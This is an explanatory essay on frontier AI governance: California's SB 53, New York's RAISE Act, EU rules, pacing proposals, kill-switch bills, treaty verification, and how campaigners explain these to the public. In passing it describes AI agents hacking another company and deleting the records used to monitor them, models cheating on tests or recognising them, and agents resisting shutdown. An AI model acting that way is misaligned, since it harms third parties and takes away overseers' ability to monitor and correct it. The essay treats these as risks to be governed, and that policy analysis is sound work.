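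Promises like these are hard to rely on when outsiders can't check them. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic also mentioned it in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. So a fairly easy way to strengthen voluntary promises is to punish companies that lie about them.

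### The state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it counts as large if its annual revenue is also above $500 million. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

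The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Those summaries matter because a company may have the most capable models for months before anyone else can use them.

SB 53 sets hardly any safety standard of its own, because each company chooses what its framework contains. The law punishes companies for breaking their frameworks or misleading people about them. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. For a company that barely counts as large, the maximum fine for a violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

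New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul's version also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, as Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reports. New York's financial regulator can write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote. The law exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

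Both laws rely heavily on companies to assess themselves. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and should make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it followed its framework, but a company can still pass by following a weak framework.

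Congress could override all of these laws, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled. That may change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though they would still face a White House that dislikes AI regulation.

### One incident and two deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer at a large developer discovers that an agent doing ordinary coding work has broken into another company's computers. The agent has also deleted entries from the records the developer uses to monitor it. The break-in caused $5 million of damage and injured nobody. After investigating for three days, the developer concludes at 9 a.m. on Thursday that the agent deceived it in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which makes this a "critical safety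 incident" under California law.

New York's deadline comes first. Its 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the December 2025 wording quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Sunday, March 7. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so that report is due on March 16 if Monday counts as the discovery, or March 19 if Thursday's conclusion does.

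The law firm analysis *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour reporting period a marked departure from California's rule. But the length of the period may matter less than when it begins. If the developer had taken three weeks to reach its conclusion, it could still have reported on time in New York, while California could argue that it discovered the incident on the first day and reported late.

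If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California would also require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Small changes to the story decide whether California requires a report at all.

| What happened instead | Report required? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke in but hid nothing | No | It injured nobody, and $5 million is far below $1 billion |
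| The agent deceived its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | No | The law exempts these tests |
| A thief copied the model's weights, with no injuries | No | Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| The developer lost control of the agent, which injured one person | Yes | Loss of control that causes an injury counts |
| The agent ran on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations | No | The model is just below the threshold |

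New York's final text shares some of California's key definitions, so it may have some of the same gaps.

The computing threshold could turn out to be the biggest gap in SB 53. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than the threshold of 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If Kaplan counts operations the way the law does, Anthropic would not have to tell California about an incident involving most of its 2026 models, however deceptive the model had been. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definition of the models it covers by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

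Once California receives the report, its emergency office must review it and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. The public can't request a copy and will see only an anonymised annual summary. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, but the office doesn't have to review their reports. New York's new office will also publish annual reports.

Neither state's reporting duty requires the developer to switch off the agent or compensate the company it attacked. The fines are for breaking the disclosure rules, so a developer that reports even a terrible incident on time has met the reporting duty.

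### European rules, lawsuits and chips

The hypothetical developer would face stricter rules in Europe. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's supplier must evaluate it, reduce the risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious harm to property can count as such an incident, with no billion-dollar minimum, so the $5 million break-in would be more likely to qualify.

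The European Commission can demand information about a model, run its own evaluation, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These powers are a much stronger response to a failed safety test than a duty to publish the result. For a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million.

The July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, also delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties will now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From December 2, 2026, the amendment will ban apps that make fake nude images of people.

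People can sue an AI company without a law specific to AI. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. Negligence law can cover dangers that no legislator thought of. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is only weeks old, so it isn't yet evidence that courts will accept the argument.

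Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. Even if it takes the threat of lawsuits seriously, it has reason to spend much less on prevention than the danger warrants. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers can pay.

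Chip controls limit who can build powerful AI but don't require anyone to build it carefully. American exporters need a licence to send the most advanced chips to China. Since November 19, 2026, the licence requirement has also covered chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, by far the harshest penalty among these routes, but smugglers still get chips through. The controls are useful for safety mainly because they could slow a competitor that ignores safeguards and because governments learn something about where chips are by licensing them.

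### Slowing the frontier down

None of these rules limits how fast AI may improve. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances so that safeguards can keep up. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before crossing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first limit, it would have to show that it could reliably monitor the model.

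News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. Under common limits, a cautious company would not have to accept that disadvantage alone. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

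A limit also needs a measure, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. The developer takes text that the model has never seen and checks the probability *p* the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. The average of −ln(*p*) is called the loss, and perplexity is e^loss, so lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely words.

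OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He says ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models master them, whereas progress in predicting text is likely to stay informative. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8.

Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but objects that loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can make it far more capable without changing the loss. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, which takes its capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, shows how badly a limit based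 on loss could fail.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have encouraged companies to do more reinforcement learning, which can reward an agent for cheating on its tests. Kaplan adds that Anthropic's larger models have scored better on alignment than its smaller ones, although this may partly be because models have become better at recognising tests.

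Kaplan would prefer to combine several measures: capability benchmarks taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside companies. The companies disagree less than it first appears, since OpenAI never proposed using perplexity alone, and Pachocki accepts that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan seems right that a single number would be too easy to get around. But more measures mean more thresholds to negotiate, and outsiders can't currently verify OpenAI's loss figures, let alone a whole set of internal tests.

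Another way to slow AI development is to make companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If a company needs 120 days to build each model with help from the last one, it can build about three a year, and a 90-day wait would cut that to 1.7. If faster AI research reduced the building time to 10 days, the company could build 36 a year with no wait, about 15 with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect in the scenario that worries people most, where AI improves itself faster than people can follow.

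The weak point is deciding what counts as developing a successor. Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment work from its 14-day rule, and a lot of research could be described as one of those.

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation but does not draft a bill. One is the waiting period. The others cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access to companies, and pacing more generally. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had already called in June for a government agency with the power to block unsafe models.

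The closest bill in Congress is the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

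### Kill switches and bans

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would apply after something had already gone wrong. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to remain able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026), and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so.

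According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could issue an order if a system sabotaged a shutdown, hid its actions from monitors, or pursued a goal its developer never intended. They could also issue one if unintended conduct by an AI caused 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Officials would have to act in proportion, for example by restricting access to a system before shutting it down. The company would carry out the order, and officials could inspect it afterwards.

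The agent that deleted its monitoring records in the March 2027 example would probably justify an order, so this bill would do what the state laws don't. But it has a serious gap, because it would cover only companies that offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased research model, like the one mostly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, seems not to be covered. A kill switch is also useless once somebody has copied the model to computers that the developer doesn't control.

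A separate kill-switch bill from Senator John Kennedy would let companies decide whether to use the switch. Kennedy tried to fast-track it on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul objected and blocked the attempt, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection stopped the bill from skipping the normal procedure, but the Senate hasn't voted it down.

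Other politicians want to forbid superintelligence altogether. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing or deploying it. They had not introduced a bill by mid-September, though Casar was still promoting one on November 30. According to the proposal's summary, the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" and systems able to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a bill in September to prohibit superintelligence. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless the government makes time for them.

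A ban is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular superintelligent system is dangerous, which may be impossible to do safely. The argument for it depends on the beliefs that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that companies won't stop in time by themselves. Supporters who think the control problem is solvable may prefer a ban that ends when researchers meet a certain standard of proof, while those who think people could never control anything that much more capable have reason to want a permanent one.

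None of the American bills has become law. In mid-September, the three Senate proposals then under discussion had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will have to be reintroduced.

### Could countries check that others were keeping an agreement?

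No treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent a misunderstanding but wouldn't limit development. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggests an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects and check that they met safety standards. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find those projects.

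This could work because large training runs need a lot of equipment. Nvidia's older H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With cooling, they would use around 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

Very few companies can manufacture such chips, so governments could register each one at the factory and check later that it was where its owner claimed. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal undeclared data centres. Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. They could ask a developer to keep records of a training run, then repeat a few randomly chosen parts and check the results against the records.

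A country might try to hide a large training run by splitting it between sites. If inspectors visited one declared site in five at random, a run split across 10 sites would have only an 11% chance of avoiding every visit (0.8^10). Random visits don't help if the sites are secret or the inspectors don't recognise what they see.

The bigger problem is that dangerous models may not need such large runs. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 2,900 of the same chips, and newer chips would reduce the number further. By Kaplan's figures, a treaty that covered only runs above 10^26 would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Lowering the threshold would cover more of them but would also mean inspecting many more ordinary businesses. Smuggled chips, stolen weights and reinforcement learning in small data centres could also weaken an agreement, and a government that decided to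 break it could expel the inspectors.

An agreement could still be worthwhile without catching every violation. It would need to reveal serious ones early enough for other countries to respond, which is easier if the violator needs a year to build something dangerous than if it needs a month.

### Objections, and how good the replies are

Competition with China is the most common objection to unilateral limits. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the limits may just change who builds the most dangerous systems. Trump expects AI to have one winner and "probably" no second place, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

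ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this underestimates how much Chinese companies gain by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have already shown to work, and use smuggled chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

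Giving up computing power also reduces progress less than one might expect, because each improvement takes several times more computing power than the last. If each improvement takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half of its supply loses about 0.3 of an improvement (log₁₀ 2). ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

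This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown gives China the lead. It is a weaker defence of a long pause, and weaker still of a permanent ban in one country, because a lead of a few months runs out. The estimates are also uncertain, and a country that steals a model's weights can catch up almost immediately. People who want a permanent ban therefore need an international agreement much more than people who want a 90-day wait do.

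Vague definitions are a bigger problem for some bills than for others. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The Lieu and Moran bill avoids this by covering only systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Sanders and Casar summary is more open to the objection because today's models already match people at many cognitive tasks. Its phrase "match or exceed" could cover products already on sale unless the final text is more precise about which tasks count and how many. Numerical thresholds are clearer, but they go out of date quickly, as California's 10^26 threshold shows. Using a number and requiring regulators to update it regularly is probably the best compromise, though it gives companies another decision to lobby over.

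Concerns about industry influence are harder to answer. AI companies understand the technology best, but they also benefit from rules they can easily satisfy. Under SB 53, they write the frameworks the state enforces. Trump, by contrast, found it suspicious that industry leaders were asking for regulation at all.

The revenue thresholds in these laws exempt most small companies, which weakens the usual worry that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Amodei also opposes a broad federal law that would override the states, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That counts in Anthropic's favour, since a single weak federal law would be convenient for it. A rule that a company helped to write can still be good if outsiders have the legal power to check whether the company follows it.

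Any delay also postpones any benefits from the delayed systems, which could include treatments for people who are ill now. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 50 years of AI's benefits. A three-month delay loses a quarter of a year's benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point (0.25 ÷ 50). A reduction that large will seem plausible to someone who expects researchers to use the three months well, but not to someone who thinks the risk is tiny or the time would be wasted. A permanent ban on superintelligence needs a stronger case because it gives up the benefits permanently, although it would still allow medical AI and other less capable systems if the law defined superintelligence narrowly enough.

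## How are governance routes explained to non-specialists?

Hardly anyone reads SB 53 or a draft treaty before forming a view on AI regulation. Most people come across the subject in a book, a video, or a campaign page with a button for emailing a politician. Anyone writing for that audience has to cut almost everything, and usually explains the danger without the policy.

### What the books and campaigns ask for

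Darren McKee wrote *Uncontrollable* (2023) for readers with no background in science. In an interview for Clearer Thinking, *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), McKee compares an AI system that games its score to a host who runs out of time before a party and stuffs the mess into a closet. McKee proposes many policies, including audits, licences, better security at AI companies and tracking of powerful chips. One reader, in *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, was disappointed that the book does not call for a shutdown, though some of its measures might lead to one in practice.

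*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a single request, a treaty banning superintelligence. On the book's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, readers can pledge to march in Washington, but the pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. At one point, the page showed 1,056 pledges. The condition sensibly addresses the collective action problem, because nobody who pledges has to risk joining a march of only 50 people.

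The campaign groups mostly ask for less effort. ControlAI wants a global prohibition on superintelligence, and PauseAI wants a treaty that can pause dangerous training runs. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, offers a message tool in *Take Action on AI*. 5 Calls, which gives Americans phone scripts on political issues, has one called *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. In November 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published Rob Wiblin's list of seven projects for people who can't switch to working on AI full time. *Taking action against AI harms* (Dash, 2026) starts from harm already done to children and gives parents and employees arguments to use at school and at work.

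| Source | Risk named first | Policy | Why it could work | Action requested | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncontrollable* | Superintelligence that people can't control | Audits, licences, transparency, chip tracking | Partial successes with landmines, ozone and nuclear weapons | Contact representatives, raise awareness, volunteer, donate | From a letter to a career |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Extinction | Treaty banning superintelligence | Countries have given up some weapons before | Pledge to march | A click now, perhaps a trip later |
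| ControlAI | Extinction | Global prohibition of superintelligence | No country wins the race, so all have reason to cooperate | Email, post a letter or call | 1–3 minutes |
| PauseAI | Existential threat | Treaty on computing power, with a way to pause training | Experts and the public support it | Email, lobby, protest, donate | From one email to organising a protest |
| Center for AI Safety | Superintelligence that might threaten human survival | "Responsible" development and regulation | No reason given | Send a message | Two steps online |
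| 5 Calls | AI slipping out of human control | AI Kill Switch Act | The bill is bipartisan | Phone a representative | A script of about 70 words |
| 80,000 Hours | AI-driven catastrophe | Pacing, ideally by treaty with China | Few experts, few chip factories, visible data centres | Talk to friends, post online, contact representatives | From a conversation to a full day |
| Dash | Harm to children | Schools drop ChatGPT; employers leave X | Others have used the same tactics | Send emails and raise objections | "A few minutes", often much more |

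Wiblin makes the most serious attempt to show that governance is feasible. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which are made in a handful of factories and housed in enormous buildings at known locations. Wiblin concludes that the US government could stop the race without much difficulty if this were its top priority. If China wouldn't agree to limits, the United States could try technical briefings, concessions and threats, with sabotage as a last resort.

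Much of this is convincing for the largest training runs, though smaller runs are easier to hide. The diplomacy is less convincing. One of Wiblin's suggested threats is to race and "win" if China won't match American restrictions. ControlAI, in *How to Help*, tells supporters that nobody can win, because the first country to build superintelligence would only be the first to cause a catastrophe. These claims conflict, though someone who reads only one of the pages won't notice. If ControlAI is right, carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so China has little reason to believe it. A credible threat would imply that the race can be won, which gives China a reason to race too.

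The groups also disagree about how much effort contacting representatives should take. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* promises that every call, email and letter "makes a massive difference", and ControlAI advertises a tool that lets British supporters email their MP in under a minute. Wiblin thinks anyone who hasn't yet spent a day trying to reach their representatives still has useful work to do. He warns that identical emails count for much less, and that a message an AI wrote isn't a credible sign that the sender cares. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* offers to draft a "personalized" message based on topics the user picks, but Wiblin counts a letter as personal only if the sender wrote it.

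Dash asks for smaller changes from people who can agree to them quickly. A head teacher can drop a chatbot next week, while a treaty needs more than one official. But dropping the chatbot protects only one school, and Dash says systemic change is the only way to stop many kinds of harm. Dash also understates the effort involved. An email to a manager may take minutes, but Dash also suggests copying in human resources, consulting a labour lawyer and asking the employer to accept legal liability. That asks much more of someone worried about their job than a letter to Congress does. Dash says others have proved these tactics effective but gives no examples.

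Videos also have limited room to explain policy. Wiblin suggests three to send to friends, and their titles mention an "AI cliff", a "terrifying line" and a cyberattack, but no policy. Longer formats can include more detail. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk based on research at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, covers an international monitoring body, limits on training and research, and the difficulty of checking that countries comply.

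### A letter to copy and send

ControlAI's *Write to your representative* is a template for people outside Britain and the United States, which have their own tools. The sender fills in the official's name and title, then their own name and where they live. The other 300 or so words are the same for everybody.

Most of the letter is about the risk. The sender writes that AI company leaders and top experts warn of extinction, and that the danger comes specifically from superintelligence. To support this, the sender quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sender points out that several of the largest companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway, and acknowledges that advanced AI could bring great benefits.

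The quotation doesn't show that experts support the policy requested in the letter. The statement is about AI in general and mentions neither superintelligence nor a ban, so someone could sign it and want more safety research, stricter testing or a treaty. Some signatories run companies that are building the technology, and they presumably don't think they have called for a law against it. The statement does show that worrying about extinction isn't a fringe position, which is worth telling an official who has never heard of the idea.

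That request is about 50 words long. The sender urges the official to call publicly for new laws, and says the legislature should form a coalition to ban superintelligence. The letter doesn't define superintelligence or set a threshold that companies must not cross. It doesn't cover who would enforce the ban, what the penalty would be, whether the ban would ever end, or what would happen if other countries refused to join. It's also unclear whether "coalition" means a group of legislators or a group of countries.

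An official could send a sympathetic reply and do nothing else. She could make a speech calling for new laws, which would satisfy the first half of the request without committing her to any particular law. With more effort, she could ask a minister what the government plans to do, request a hearing, or find colleagues willing to draft a bill. If her country already has a relevant bill, she could support it, but she would have to guess whether the sender likes it. ControlAI addresses the letter to a "local representative", so it might well reach a local councillor, who could do very little.

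The letter's vagueness is understandable because a template for the whole world can't name each country's bills. ControlAI publishes policy briefings separately, and the sender offers more information in the letter. But someone who copied it in two minutes may not be able to answer the first follow-up question. A sender could improve the letter considerably by adding a sentence about why they care, naming one bill or committee, and asking whether the official will support it.

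PauseAI's *Email Builder* produces a more specific letter. It includes a request for treaty negotiations on computing power and a mechanism for pausing dangerous training runs, ideally before they start. PauseAI also explains why one country can't easily act alone, and encourages senders to mention the recipient's work and their own reasons. The letter still has no threshold or enforcement plan, and it relies on more claims that an official could dispute. 5 Calls has the clearest request, because the caller gives a bill number and asks the representative to cosponsor it, which is a yes-or-no decision.

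### Treaties, medicines and switches

Nuclear treaties, the favourite precedent, show that rivals who distrust each other can agree on limits and check that both sides keep them. Scher, for example, cites the START treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and compares decommissioning a data centre to decommissioning nuclear weapons.

Nuclear treaties are a worse guide to how well a ban on superintelligence would have to work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 191 countries are parties to the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired them. The world has survived four more nuclear powers, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it would survive one superintelligence, so by their argument their treaty would have to work much better than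 the nuclear one. It would also have to come quickly, whereas the first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. McKee is more careful with these precedents and calls the record on nuclear weapons a mixed success. He hopes for the same with AI, which is reasonable for someone who expects partial measures to help, but not for someone who thinks a single failure would kill everyone.

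People also compare AI regulation with drug approval. The comparison conveys the simple and important rule that a company can't sell a product until it has shown a regulator that the product is safe enough. But an AI model, unlike a pill, may behave differently when it recognises a test. A medicine also mainly endangers the people who take it, whereas the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so approval before sale would have come too late to protect the company. McKee would have companies pass safety checks before training as well as before release. Companies would also predict each model's abilities in writing beforehand, much as scientists register a trial, and a company whose predictions were repeatedly wrong would have less freedom to build its next model.

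"Kill switch" is the most vivid image and probably the most misleading. In a release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act adds the image of a car with human hands on the wheel and a foot ready at the brake. Both images convey that someone should be able to stop a dangerous system quickly. They also suggest that there is one system in one place, and that stopping it would cause little disruption. McKee had already explained in 2023 why this might not be true, using the internet as an example. Too many people depend on the internet to shut it off, countries would never agree on when to do so, and a switch would be an obvious target for terrorists. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed McKee, added that an AI agent might have a reason to resist, unlike the internet, which has no goals.

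The "kill switch" image also doesn't show who could order a shutdown. In the 5 Calls script, the caller asks that companies have the tools to regain control of their technology. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) led with another part of the same bill, the government's power to order a shutdown. A caller who distrusts the federal government could agree with everything in the script and still oppose the bill.

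### Experts and majorities

Most people can't judge the technical arguments, so it is reasonable for them to care what experts think, but campaigners tend to overstate what expert opinion shows. In PauseAI's letter, the sender writes that AI safety scientists put the chance of superintelligence ending humanity at 30% on average. People who think the risk is high are more likely to become AI safety scientists, so the figure partly reflects who chose the job, and an average can also hide enormous disagreement.

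Endorsements need the same care. Wiblin suggests telling representatives that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed pacing. They have, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects a pause, so his support for pacing is not an argument for a ban. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and recommended its proposals for "serious consideration", but said he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction.

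Polls are useful to a politician who assumes that only a few enthusiasts want regulation. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if this slows development. The four-in-five result is better evidence of support for regulation because the question mentioned a drawback. PauseAI's letter cites a 63% majority for rules that would stop companies building superintelligence, but doesn't give the pollster or the date. People who think AI is moving too fast may not support inspections of data centres or limits on research.

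A majority can also care too little about an issue to matter. Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, whatever their opinion on it. Suppose 63 voters in 100 favour a ban and 37 oppose it, but only 3% of the supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 15% of the opponents. A politician who backs the ban gains about two votes and loses five or six. Wiblin acknowledges this problem, and many of his projects aim to make people who already agree care more.

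### One clear request, or the whole argument?

Campaigners have good reasons to simplify. One demand is easier for thousands of strangers to repeat than McKee's list of policies. Specialist language also puts people off. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", wording that is unlikely to persuade many passers-by to join.

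Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues for talking to politicians directly about extinction rather than about deepfakes or bioterrorism. He says that listeners notice when someone is pushing an issue they privately think is secondary, and that elected officials have responded better to frank conversations about superintelligence. He adds that solving the smaller problems wouldn't remove the risk of extinction, and that there may be no time to introduce people to it gradually. His point about honesty is the strongest. His evidence that frankness works comes mainly from his own meetings, with officials who were willing to talk to him. But Dash tells parents to argue about child safety because schools tend to dismiss arguments about jobs, copyright or the environment. That isn't necessarily dishonest, since Dash plainly cares most about the children.

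Campaigners can be direct about the danger without hiding their doubts, but some recommend something close to hiding them. PauseAI's *Take action* tells supporters to leave out caveats by default and save them for questions or footnotes. Campaign advice can also contain errors. Wiblin suggests telling representatives that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked another company, but only about 700 took part in the attack. The correct number is alarming enough, and the error gives a sceptical official an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the letter.

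A campaign built around a single request can also support measures that fall short of it. ControlAI tells supporters that it doesn't back policies that fail to deal with extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres. Yet it supplied the 5 Calls text for the AI Kill Switch Act, which wouldn't prohibit superintelligence. Connor Leahy, who directs its American work, called the bill a step in the right direction and said more was needed. This is ordinary political compromise and seems to me a sensible strategy, but supporters who have heard that only a prohibition is enough deserve an explanation.

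Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares object that the policy can't be separated from the details they leave out. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier shares their worry about superintelligence but argues that their proposals follow from particular beliefs, such as that one AI will improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond. If progress is more gradual, people may have several chances to catch and correct dangerous systems, and research on today's models is worth much more. Yudkowsky replied that his case doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Collier also reports that more mainstream safety groups consider the book's proposed limits on chips impossible to implement and ruinous for the economy. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the book's explanation of the risk to general readers but suggests skipping the last part. McKee, commenting on the rival book, thinks it could have been 15% longer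 to explain how its policies would work.

People also disagree about whether to rely on a single measure. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill rejects the charge that he is staking humanity's future on one approach. He thinks a global ban comes closer to doing that, and would rather try many measures at once. His approach is harder to sum up in a slogan, but it doesn't fail completely if one government refuses to sign an agreement.

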